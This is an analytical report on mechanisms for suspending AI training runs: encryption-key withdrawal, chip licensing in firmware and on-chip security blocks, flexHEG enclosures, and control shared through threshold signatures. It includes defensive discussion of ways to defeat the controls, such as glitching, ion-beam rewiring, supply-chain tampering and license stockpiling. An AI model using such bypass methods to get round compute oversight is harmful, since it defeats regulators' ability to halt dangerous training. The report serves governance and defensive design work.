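If the key were withdrawn at 12:00, this run would stop by 12:15 and lose almost nothing. The software can make the final save even after the key service refuses access, if it encrypts new data keys with a public key whose private half stays with that service. The run can then always save its work, but needs permission to load it again, because only the private key can decrypt the data keys.

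Step 6 is the weak point because the key service can't erase anything from a distant chip. It relies on the software to erase its own keys. Attestation gives the service good evidence that the approved version is running, but someone still has to read that software and confirm that it stops. Developers change their training code often, so a practical design would put the renewal step in a small separate layer that the training code can't alter. Reviewers could then approve the layer once and ignore most later changes to the training code.

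### Conditions set by a third party

A regulator or independent auditor that held the key could attach conditions to each renewal. Google already sells something similar for ordinary data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* describes keys with a policy attached. Each request to use a key includes a code for the reason, and the policy determines whether the request is allowed. With some outside key managers, only the outside manager enforces the policy.

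Google's codes identify who wants the data and why, for example the customer itself or Google staff who are answering a support ticket. A training authority would need different conditions. It could require that:

- the attestation shows approved software;
- the software's own count of operations is below the limit that the authority approved;
- the developer has filed its latest safety tests;
- no suspension order is in force.

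The authority could check all of this without seeing the weights. It could also refuse to unwrap the keys for copies of the checkpoint at other sites, which an order to one provider wouldn't cover.

However, Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that denying requests for the customer's own access, or for Google's routine system operations, makes the customer's service unavailable. Denying some other requests makes it harder for Google to recover from outages. An authority trying to block one activity could easily stop the whole training run by accident.

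A larger problem is that the authority's key restrains the developer only if the developer has no other way to read its checkpoints. A developer that kept a readable copy could resume training elsewhere. The training software would therefore have to save checkpoints that the developer can't open without the authority's consent. Developers regularly test partly trained models, so they would have to run those tests inside approved environments. They would probably resist these requirements more than they would resist an audit.

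Current products are designed to protect the customer rather than restrict it. Nvidia lists three ways to use confidential computing, and all of them put the customer in control of the software. In the version for AI labs with dedicated machines, the trust boundary includes the lab's administrators but excludes the infrastructure owner. This suits a developer that distrusts its provider, but a regulator would need a version that also excludes the developer's administrators. It would also need a legal requirement that large training runs use that version, because a developer can otherwise train with confidential mode off.

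### What current chips support

Support for confidential computing is good within one server and much less certain across many. Confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 chips does not encrypt the chip's main memory or the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports both gaps and says the Blackwell generation closes them. Nvidia offers a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight chips of the H100's generation.

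Nvidia's list of supported hardware for confidential containers (packaged programs that run in protected virtual machines) includes the Blackwell B200, singly and in groups. All the GPUs in a server must belong to one protected virtual machine. This limits large training runs little, since they use whole servers anyway.

Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs. Each training step took 15.8 seconds with confidential mode on and 13.95 seconds with it off, a slowdown of 13%. For a model with a different design, the slowdown was 11%. When they used less precise numbers to speed up the first model, the slowdown rose to 24%. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A slowdown of 10 to 13% would add about a week to a 60-day run.

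A frontier training run also has to move data between servers, and how much confidential mode would slow this is unknown. GPUs in different servers normally send data over the network directly from one chip's memory to another's. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks these direct transfers, so the data has to pass through both servers' main processors. Transfers between a GPU and its processor ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, because only one processor core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but a slow connection would delay every training step, because the chips pool their results at each one. A new standard called TDISP would bring the network cards inside the protected area and allow direct transfers again, but in June 2026 their system did not yet support it.

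Nvidia's newer Rubin chips extend the protected area from one server to a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that it will run nearly as fast as unencrypted computing. Meta's cluster of 83,000 GPUs would fill about 1,150 such racks.

In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, presented the company's method for confidential computing across several machines and listed problems the industry has yet to solve. Dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches have to prove that they form one trusted system. Otherwise an attacker could pass along a genuine report from a different machine or swap in an untrusted part. The industry also lacks common standards for attestation policies.

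### What a key cannot do

A customer that holds its own encryption keys can stop a provider from using its data, but has no guarantee of continued service. If SpaceX ended its contracts with Anthropic, Anthropic could use its keys to keep SpaceX from reading Anthropic's stored checkpoints, but would still need new chips and a copy of the checkpoints somewhere else.

A key also does not restrain the party that holds it. A regulator could order a developer to withdraw its own key, but would then have to rely on the developer to obey, as it does when the developer owns the chips.

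Withholding the key doesn't disable the chips. The provider can rent them to someone else, or the same developer can start a new run on them with other data and another key. Withholding the key therefore achieves very little if a regulator wants less training overall. It is more effective against one particular model, because if every copy of that model's checkpoints is locked, the developer has to train it again from scratch, which could set the developer back months.

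## Permission built into the chip

A provider can ignore an order to stop, and withholding an encryption key leaves the chips free for other work. Building the permission into the chip would deal with both problems. If a chip computes only while it has a current license, an authority can stop it without help from anyone at the site.

A stolen chip would soon be useless, and the buyer of a smuggled one would have to keep applying for licenses under false pretences. A developer that owns the building, the generators and the chips would still have to stop training once its licenses lapsed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) adds that if inspectors find chips missing from a data center, the regulator can stop licensing those chips wherever they are.

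The main attraction of building permission into the chip is control over chips in countries that would not enforce another government's order. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have reached countries under US export controls. They suggest licensing chips that go to places where theft or resale is likely. Petrie thinks chip makers might cooperate if this let them sell to customers whom the export rules now exclude.

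### Offline licensing

Two reports from January 2024 proposed offline licensing for AI chips, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security and the other by Kulp and colleagues for RAND. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the RAND version uses a license to set how much work a chip may do, a meter to count that work, and a throttle to stop or slow the chip when the allowance runs out.

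The effect of a suspension depends on what the meter counts. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. But the count rises whether the chip is training a model or answering users, so a lapsed license stops both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that a budget corresponds to a training run of a certain size.

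O'Gara and colleagues also list data traffic between chips as something to meter. A license that limited only this traffic would stop training across thousands of chips without affecting small jobs. It would still interfere with serving some models to users, since companies run their largest models across several chips.

### A license check in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design changes the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, and needs no new hardware. Each license is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of one chip and a license number, all signed with the regulator's private key. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, just under seven days of work for a chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz.

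1. When the chip starts, it checks that the chip maker signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a license with the right chip ID, a valid signature and a higher number than any license it has already used.
3. If it finds none, it reports an error and the chip does no computing.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the license again, and raises the allowance.
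5. The allowance falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 2.

The chip also has to reject older firmware, or its owner could reinstall a version without the check. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary security features, but he couldn't tell how much spare secure memory it has. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Owners could install the firmware update on chips they already had. Governments could require them to, or could make future purchases easier to approve for owners who did.

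The weakness is that one piece of software makes the decision. If a signed release has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it indefinitely on any chip that hasn't been updated. Someone who stole the chip maker's signing key could issue firmware with no license check. Petrie also accepts that the design is open to physical attacks, though he expects these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Owners could also stockpile licenses and keep using their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving signed evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

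Memory is another constraint. The chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that nobody can reset, and recording each license would use one up. With 100 bits and a five-year life, each license would have to last about 18 days, which is a long time to wait for a suspension to take effect. Petrie proposed instead that the chip send the regulator a request containing random data and accept only a license signed for that request. The chip then needs no permanent record of old licenses.

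### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025, builds on this exchange and proposes moving the check from firmware into thousands of small circuits on each chip, called security blocks. Each block runs the license cycle from the earlier example independently, with its own random nonce and an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the chip's owner forwards them to the authorizer, which signs a license for each one. A valid license raises that block's allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. The block halts the logic it controls when its allowance is zero.

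The check doesn't depend on trusting the controller, the network or the owner, because the most they can do is lose or delay messages. Each block must halt logic that the chip can't work without. In some blocks that logic might add numbers, and in others it might route data, sending a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1.

A chip's allowance starts at zero whenever it powers on. This helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug the chip to take it and so loses any remaining allowance. But it hurts honest owners when a chip restarts while the authorizer is unreachable, because the chip stays idle until the link returns.

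Wiring the authorizer's public key into each block at the factory prevents anyone from substituting another key later, but it also means that nobody can replace the key on existing chips if a thief steals the matching private key. (Who should hold that private key is a separate question, covered in the section on shared control.)

### Checking the numbers

Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block is plausible. A published circuit for elliptic-curve signatures uses fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds about 70, which leaves a few thousand for the counter and the other logic. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. They would take up about the same share of the chip's area if they were packed as densely as everything else.

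Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. He says that protection against glitches and against attackers who measure a chip's power use would take up more space. Petrie's main design doesn't need the protection against power measurement, because the block stores only a public key and has no secret to leak. Protection against glitches would still make the block larger, but even if each block were five times larger, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

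Petrie estimates that a new nonce has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching an old one, but the calculation contains a harmless error. He multiplies a million chips by 1,000 blocks per chip, two licenses a day and five years, and gets 36 trillion licenses instead of 3.65 trillion. The corrected chance is about 10⁻²⁶. His result would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Even at the higher figure, an attacker who could draw a billion nonces a second for a year would have about a three in a billion chance of a single match. This assumes that the nonces are truly random, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one.

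The volume of messages is more of a problem. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and each block needs two licenses a day, the authorizer would have to sign about 7,000 licenses a second for a training run on 30,000 chips, and about 230,000 a second for a million chips. It could sign batches of nonces together, but this would make the blocks more complicated.

Petrie says each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, enough for about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would have to send 160 kilobytes, and a 30,000-chip cluster would send nearly 5 gigabytes each time it renewed its licenses. Petrie acknowledges that owners may worry about data leaking out this way, especially from sites they keep off the internet. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an owner would struggle to confirm that the blocks were sending only nonces.

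### Why many locks help the defender

Petrie's design reverses the advantage that attackers usually have in computer security, where a single gap the defender missed can be enough. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, because the other blocks still halt the logic around them.

Suppose an attacker can disable one block 99% of the time but ruins the chip in the other 1% of attempts. If the chip has 1,000 blocks and the attacker has to disable them all, about one chip in 23,000 survives.

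Petrie says in the introduction that the attacker has to defeat "every single" block, but later says the majority of blocks. An attacker who could work around some dead circuits would have an easier task than the example suggests.

More importantly, having many blocks helps only against attacks that someone has to repeat for each block. A flaw in the shared design, or a stolen signing key, defeats all of them at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that work differently from the main design:

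| Kind of block | How it checks a license | What it does without | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | The nonce combines the block's ID with a count of licenses used, kept in about 2,000 write-once bits | Random numbers | Writing the bits needs an outside voltage source, which an attacker might disable |
| Shared key | The block and the authorizer hold the same secret key | Public-key cryptography, which quantum computers might break | An attacker might extract the key from the chip |
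| Secret bits | Each license has to contain 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce selects which | All cryptography | Every license reveals some of the bits |

For the block with secret bits, Petrie estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of licenses would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another. At one guess per second, that takes about a year. But the estimate assumes a typical nonce. If the attacker can keep restarting the block to get new nonces, he can wait for one that mostly requires bits he has already seen, and forge a license much sooner.

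Having many blocks also makes accidental failures more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to work when it should, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block, or about 300 chips in a 30,000-chip cluster. Petrie says chip makers can control this risk with the methods they use for the other circuits in a chip, but the blocks would have to be extremely reliable.

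### Physical attacks

Petrie wants the design to stop a secret, privately funded project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious aim is to resist a government that has the chips and doesn't mind who knows it is attacking them.

**Glitching** means briefly disturbing the chip's voltage, or firing a laser at the chip, to make a circuit block skip its license check. A laser has to hit blocks individually, but a drop in voltage can affect the whole chip. Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't make them all skip. Detectors could also reset a block's allowance to zero when they sense a glitch.

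**Rewiring the chip.** A focused ion beam can cut and rebuild the connections inside a chip. Petrie notes that the most common of these tools can't resolve features as small as those on advanced AI chips. He would also place the security circuits right next to the logic they control, so that a careless cut breaks both. Unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each could take 100 million edits. At one edit a minute, a single machine would need about 190 years and a hundred machines about two. A rich attacker might accept two years, but would also have to make almost no mistakes.

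**Avoiding the blocks.** An attacker could rewrite a program so that it uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that every route for data or calculations passes through several blocks.

**Tampering before the chip is sold.** Someone at the chip designer or factory could insert a hidden way around the blocks. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a government. A hidden change to the design affects every chip made from it, whereas even a well-equipped state can't realistically edit thousands of chips one by one. To detect tampering, Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits.

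Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable. For companies and private groups, it is enough that breaking it costs more than complying. For governments, he would accept hardware that can be broken, provided that attacks leave evidence inspectors can find later. This standard is reasonable for deterring a country that values an agreement, but it gives much less protection against one that plans to leave it anyway and needs the chips to work for only a few months.

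### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

The RAND proposal has a gentler penalty. According to Ansari, a chip whose license expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 30,000 chips would do the work of 300, and a 60-day training run would take more than 16 years. This would effectively halt training, but the owner could still run diagnostics and perhaps save a final checkpoint.

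In Petrie's 2025 design, each block counts its own operations, so the blocks could run out of allowance at slightly different times. Until all of them had stopped, the chip might produce wrong results instead of none, and the training run could save a damaged checkpoint. To avoid this, a developer would need software that saves the work and stops the job while every block still has some allowance left.

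In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 to test ways of slowing a chip by restricting its memory system. They cut several resources to as little as an eighth of normal. Shrinking the L2 cache, a store of data shared by the whole chip, reduced performance by up to 80% when the chip was processing a user's prompt. Making the cache slower to respond reduced performance by 80% when the chip was generating an answer, but had almost no effect on prompt processing. The added circuits were tiny, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

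These methods are much weaker than the 1% fallback. A chip slowed by 80% would still finish a 60-day run in 300 days. Ma and colleagues tested only the running of finished models, not training, and assumed nobody could alter the chip's hardware. Their results are more useful to an authority that wants to slow a suspicious workload while it investigates.

### Checking rules on the device

The designs so far can stop a chip but can't detect what it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective device, called a flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. The circuits that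 do this are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

The guarantee processor could require a license only for certain kinds of work, such as training runs above a set size. An authority could then suspend a developer's training without taking its products offline. Petrie's firmware and security blocks don't allow this in their basic form. The license has to expire because the owner could block a stop signal.

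When a license expires, the device could also fall back to a baseline set of rules that always allows some uses. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, since it limits what the authority can take away. They give two examples:

- The chip could always work in a cluster too small to do anything very dangerous. The device would have to verify that the cluster's connection to the outside was too slow for it to join a larger one.
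- The chip could always run specific programs that authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place.

The baseline would protect nobody if an authority could rewrite it, so it has to be fixed, which makes any loophole permanent. An authority might also approve a model and discover years later that it was dangerous. Petrie and colleagues recognise both problems and do not claim to have solved them.

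The device could also be designed to stop working unless it installs a signed firmware update every three months or so. The updates are meant to fix bugs and change the rules, but whoever signs them could also disable the device within about three months by withholding the next one, even if the rules don't mention licenses.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had a more ambitious goal of devices that would check the rules themselves, so that governments would need no chip registry, location tracking or human inspections. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect whether its user has bad intentions, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a device to test for one. It would also be unwise to trust a new device completely before it had been widely used. They therefore expect early versions to need occasional inspections,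 which require a record of who owns each device and where it is.

Compared with security blocks, a single enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences, but Ansari notes that it is also a single point of failure. Because all data passes through the guarantee processor, it could also slow the chip, though nobody has yet published by how much. He would use the performance counters already on chips for domestic rules in the near term, where providers cooperate, and keep enclosures for international agreements. The counters are easy to adapt but also easy to attack, because they were built for debugging.

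### What exists and what is only a design

Several of the required features already exist in commercial chips. The H100 checks the signature on its firmware, can prove its identity, and counts its operations and memory traffic. Intel's On Demand scheme lets customers unlock functions built into its processors by buying a license. This shows that a chip maker can run a licensing system commercially, but it gives little evidence about how secure such a system would be against an owner who has physical possession of the chip and a strong reason to bypass the licensing.

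Complete systems are much less advanced. In April 2026 Ansari put hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing in his "requires R&D" category, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie's 2024 estimate that a robust firmware version could be ready within six months is therefore better evidence of how simple the design is than of whether anyone will build it. A chip maker has to agree to build it, and Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips (see the section on the case against any outside switch).

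*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a paper from outside AI governance, describes the closest thing to a working example, a gate built between a processor and a small AI accelerator on a programmable chip. A separate board approves each job in advance by encrypting its full list of settings along with a sequence number. The gate releases a job only if all of it is genuine and its number is higher than that of any earlier job. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or roughly two milliseconds to one pass through the model.

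This is good evidence that single-use permissions can work in real hardware with little loss of speed. But El-Hadedy designed the gate to stop faulty or hostile software, not physical attacks. Someone trustworthy must also control the gate's reset, because a reset erases its key and its record of past jobs. In a training data center, the owner controls the reset and may be the party the authority wants to restrain.

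An authority that approves individual workloads has to know what each one will do before it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates workload approval on AI chips as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that the approver may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Developers guard their algorithms closely, so they would probably be more willing to accept a simple time-limited license.

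Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are cautious about chip security features in general. They expect that states could get around these features until researchers make substantial progress, and that some insecure chips might have to be replaced. They see more scope for adding separate monitoring devices to existing data centers. Such devices can record what the chips are doing, but they don't let an outside party suspend access to the chips.

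### Chips already in use

An off-switch built into new chips would not affect the millions already installed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a long transition in which much of the world's computing power remains outside any hardware controls, but argues that this share will fall as owners replace their chips, provided that every new chip has the mechanism.

The rapid growth of computing power strengthens this reply. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and every new chip needed a license, unlicensed chips would provide at most half of that computing power after ten months and less than 4% after four years, even if nobody retired any. A frontier developer needs the newest chips in large numbers, so it would soon have to use licensed ones.

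But the same growth also means that the later licensing starts, the more unlicensed chips there will be. Ansari reports that Aarne and colleagues estimated leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. A chip maker that started in October 2026 would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. If computing power kept doubling every ten months, the stock of unlicensed chips would grow to between 3.5 and 28 times its starting size before the first licensed chip went on sale.

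The last 4% would still equal all the computing power that existed when licensing began, enough to train models as large as the biggest of that time. Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices could govern only the most compute-intensive work, and that some people will always have access to other chips. Anyone who expected a suspension would have a reason to hoard older chips, which might raise their price. A firmware license could bring some of those chips under control sooner, but only if their owners installed it.

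## Control shared between several parties

If every new AI chip needs a license, whoever signs the licenses can stop any company's training run, and anyone who steals the signing key can keep a forbidden run going. Dividing the power to sign among several parties reduces both dangers, but by different amounts, which depend largely on whether the parties have to agree before training stops or before it continues.

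### Why no one should hold the switch alone

Every party that might control access to the compute has some reason to misuse that control. A developer could continue a run that everyone else considers dangerous. A provider could cut off a customer that competes with it, and a government could stop a foreign company's run to help its own industry. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one authority disable their chips remotely, because of the political leverage it would create.

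Sastry and colleagues suggest software and hardware that start a large workload only after every required party has signed it. Within one country, the signatures could come from regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues think only extreme risks might justify such a requirement.

Shared control has been compared with permissive action links, the multi-person locks on nuclear weapons, which reduce the risk that one careless or malicious person unlocks a weapon. The comparison is weaker for a training run. A nuclear weapon stays locked for almost all of its life, so in peacetime a lock that sometimes fails to open does little harm. A training run has to continue for weeks or months, and if it needs several signatures every day, the signing can fail on any of those days. The people who unlock a weapon also usually answer to one government, whereas the parties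 sharing control of a training run, such as a regulator, an auditor and a rival state, may want different things.

Sastry and colleagues warn that shared control, while making it harder for one party to act recklessly, also gives enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked progress before, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve.

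Petrie and colleagues extend shared control to states. Their flexHEG device could block large new training runs until several governments approved them, or enforce rules set by a quorum of states. According to a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), no member could suddenly abandon the rules. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the arrangement by producing chips without the device, but the others would have time to react.

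### Agreeing to stop and agreeing to continue

Suppose that a regulator and an independent auditor share control of a training run. They could both have to sign an order before the provider stops the chips. Or they could both have to sign each license that lets the chips continue. Both are forms of dual control, but they have nearly opposite effects:

| Situation | Both must sign an order to stop | Both must sign permission to continue |
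|---|---|---|
| Only the regulator wants to stop | Training continues | Training stops when the license runs out |
| Both want to stop | Training stops | Training stops when the license runs out |
| Nobody can reach the auditor | Training continues, and the regulator can't stop it | Training stops when the license runs out |
| A thief has the auditor's key | The thief can't cause a false stop alone | The thief can't extend the run alone |
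| The auditor loses its key for good | Nobody can order a stop | Nobody can license the chips again |

Requiring two parties to approve a stop order guards against false stops. If both must also approve permission to continue, forged permission becomes less of a risk, but each party gets a veto and can cause a false stop by doing nothing.

With expiring licenses, two parties can't require joint approval both to license a chip and to stop it. The only way to stop a chip is to withhold its license, so if stopping it requires both parties, either one must be able to license it alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests this arrangement for states. If a license from any one major state is enough, only all of them together can disable a chip. This protects a country from being cut off by its rivals, but a thief needs only one key, and a government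 that wants its own companies to continue can keep licensing them.

Parties that share control can require agreement either before training is stopped or before it continues. The better rule depends on whether it would be worse to stop a run wrongly or to let one continue wrongly. Requiring agreement before a stop suits a dispute over a missed audit, while requiring it before training continues suits a run that might itself be dangerous, if the parties accept some false stops.

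Under a quorum rule, the run continues only if at least *k* of *n* holders sign, so *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop it. If two of two must sign, one refusal stops the run. With more holders, the rule can prevent any one of them from continuing or stopping the run alone. If three of five must sign, for example, it takes three signatures to continue and three refusals to stop.

### Split keys and threshold signatures

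The simplest way to enforce a quorum is to give each holder a separate key and have the chip count signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another companion to the flexHEG proposal, contains a short program that does this for updates to a device's rules. The device computes a fingerprint of the update, skips any signatures that are repeats or come from unknown signers, and checks the rest against the fingerprint using each signer's public key. Once it has counted *k* valid signatures, it accepts the update.

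If each holder signs with their own key, the signatures show exactly who approved what, but the device has to store every holder's public key and check several signatures. That would be awkward for Petrie's security blocks, which each have only one public key.

Another method is to split one private key into shares. For a two-of-three rule, the key is a number, and the person setting up the system draws a straight line whose height at zero equals that number. Suppose that the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. The holders receive the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero. A three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to fix. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around,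 like the hours on a clock.)

A split key is vulnerable when it is used, because its holders have to put it back together. Whoever controls the machine where they do this can copy the whole key and use it without them from then on.

With a threshold signature, each holder uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and any *k* parts combine into a complete signature without anyone reassembling the key. The chip checks the result with one public key, as it would any ordinary signature, so the method could work with Petrie's blocks. The holders should create their shares jointly, since a machine that generated the key and then divided it could keep a copy.

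Threshold signatures make it easier to replace a holder, because the group can compute new shares of the same key without changing the chips. But any *k* of the old shares can still produce a valid signature, so holders must erase enough of them that fewer than *k* remain. The signature doesn't normally reveal which holders took part, so a public body would need to keep a separate record of who signed.

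### Theft, absence and loss

Under a *k* of *n* rule, a thief needs *k* keys to forge permission. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen during a run, each holder is unreachable 5% of the time when a license is due, and all these events are independent.

Under two of two, the chance that a thief gets both keys is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Both holders are available 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or 90.25%, so renewal fails 9.75% of the time. For the other rules, the calculation adds up every combination of thefts or absences that would be enough:

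| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery | Chance that a renewal fails | Refusals that stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 3.96% | 0.25% | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 9.75% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 3 |

Adding a second holder makes one risk better and the other worse, whichever way the rule is written. Three of five improves on a single holder in both respects. Over 60 daily renewals, two of two would fail about six times, while three of five would have about a 7% chance of failing at all. (The section on long training runs covers what a missed renewal costs.)

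It takes as many lost keys as refusals to block licensing, but lost keys block it permanently. If *n* − *k* + 1 holders lose their keys and have no backups, nobody can license the chips again. Backups reduce this risk but give thieves more copies to steal.

Even experts can lose cryptographic keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptography, had to void an online election because one of its three trustees lost his part of the key needed to decrypt the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. It will now require two of the three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Losing a key that is wired into a chip would be harder to fix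 than a voided election, because the owner would have to buy a new chip.

The figures in the table are probably too optimistic, because thefts and absences are unlikely to be independent. Five holders might all buy the same model of hardware security module (HSM), and one flaw in it would expose every key. Suppose each key still has a 2% chance of theft, but a quarter of that risk comes from a flaw that exposes all the keys at once. If three of five keys are required, the chance of forgery rises about 65-fold, from 0.008% to 0.50%. If two of two are required, it is 0.52%, so the three extra holders add almost no protection against forgery.

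Under a three-of-five rule, a thief can also choose the three most careless holders and rob only them. A public holiday, a network failure or a war can make several holders unavailable at once. Refusals are even more likely to coincide, since allied governments tend to act together. Holders could make simultaneous failures less likely by using different equipment, software and networks in different countries, but it would be much harder to make their political decisions independent.

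### Who the holders might be

If one government can give orders to five agencies, they are, for most purposes, a single holder. The same applies to private auditors in one country if its government can compel them to sign or refuse. Auditors who depend on the developer for their fees may be reluctant to stop its run.

The developer or its provider could also hold a key, but either would nearly always sign to let training continue. If three of five keys were needed and they held two, they would need only one more signature. It would be safer to give them no keys and let them apply for licenses.

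For an agreement between states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects the parties sharing control to be a few major states or blocs, each with a veto over new rules. Smaller states could share a veto as a group. Each added party makes agreement slower, which limits how large the group can grow. New restrictions would also have to wait until the party least worried about the risk agreed to them.

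The paper's main alternative is a vote in which states, and perhaps some large companies, have different numbers of votes. Major states would probably resist this, since the others could outvote them and, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The paper says a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a rule that requires *k* out of *n* votes, but it actually needs one more. If a rule requires seven votes out of ten, a state with three can't block it, because the other seven are enough.

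Rival states would also have to prefer sharing control to breaking the agreement. The paper models this with two rivals. Each gets a value of 1 from cooperating, 1.5 from winning an AI race, and nothing from losing the race or from a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of happening if they race. A state that breaks the agreement first can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning, which is more than the 1 it gets from cooperating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. This threshold depends heavily on the chosen values, and falls to 56% if winning is worth 2. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass them may also be tempted to break the agreement, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

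The design must also specify who can replace a holder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would let an update change the list of signers or the number required, and suggests a higher quorum for major updates than for small adjustments. Changing the list should require the highest quorum, because if three of five signers were enough, any three could expel the other two.

### What the holders need to see

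Holders can't review every job on every chip, so the rules have to specify which training runs need their approval. There is little agreement on where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international controls, and only four give thresholds. All four would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. Lower thresholds would give the holders far more requests to consider.

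The holders need enough information about each training run to judge its risk, but the developer will want to protect its methods. Sastry and colleagues warn that disclosures to the holders must be carefully limited. Each additional holder is also another place the information could leak from, and some holders may be governments with competing AI companies.

The amount of computing is the easiest thing to show without revealing much else. In the flexHEG design, each chip's guarantee processor keeps a list of all the chips whose work has contributed to its data, with a count of operations for each. The list is sent with the data, and the receiving chip adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists.

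Each chip keeps a list with a separate entry for each chip's operations, so that no work is counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only one total, A might add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, the total is correctly 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes. The parties sharing control would see only a signed statement that the run had used, for example, fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

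A developer could try to hide earlier work by feeding its results into a new run as if they were ordinary training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that auditors inspect samples of incoming data, or that the system delay the data by months to make chaining runs together very slow.

The holders can't judge whether a model is safe from a count of operations, and a device can't easily summarise a model's safety in one signed statement. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a holder's representative study detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. Holders who doubt the records could have part of the training run repeated in a data center that all sides trust, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

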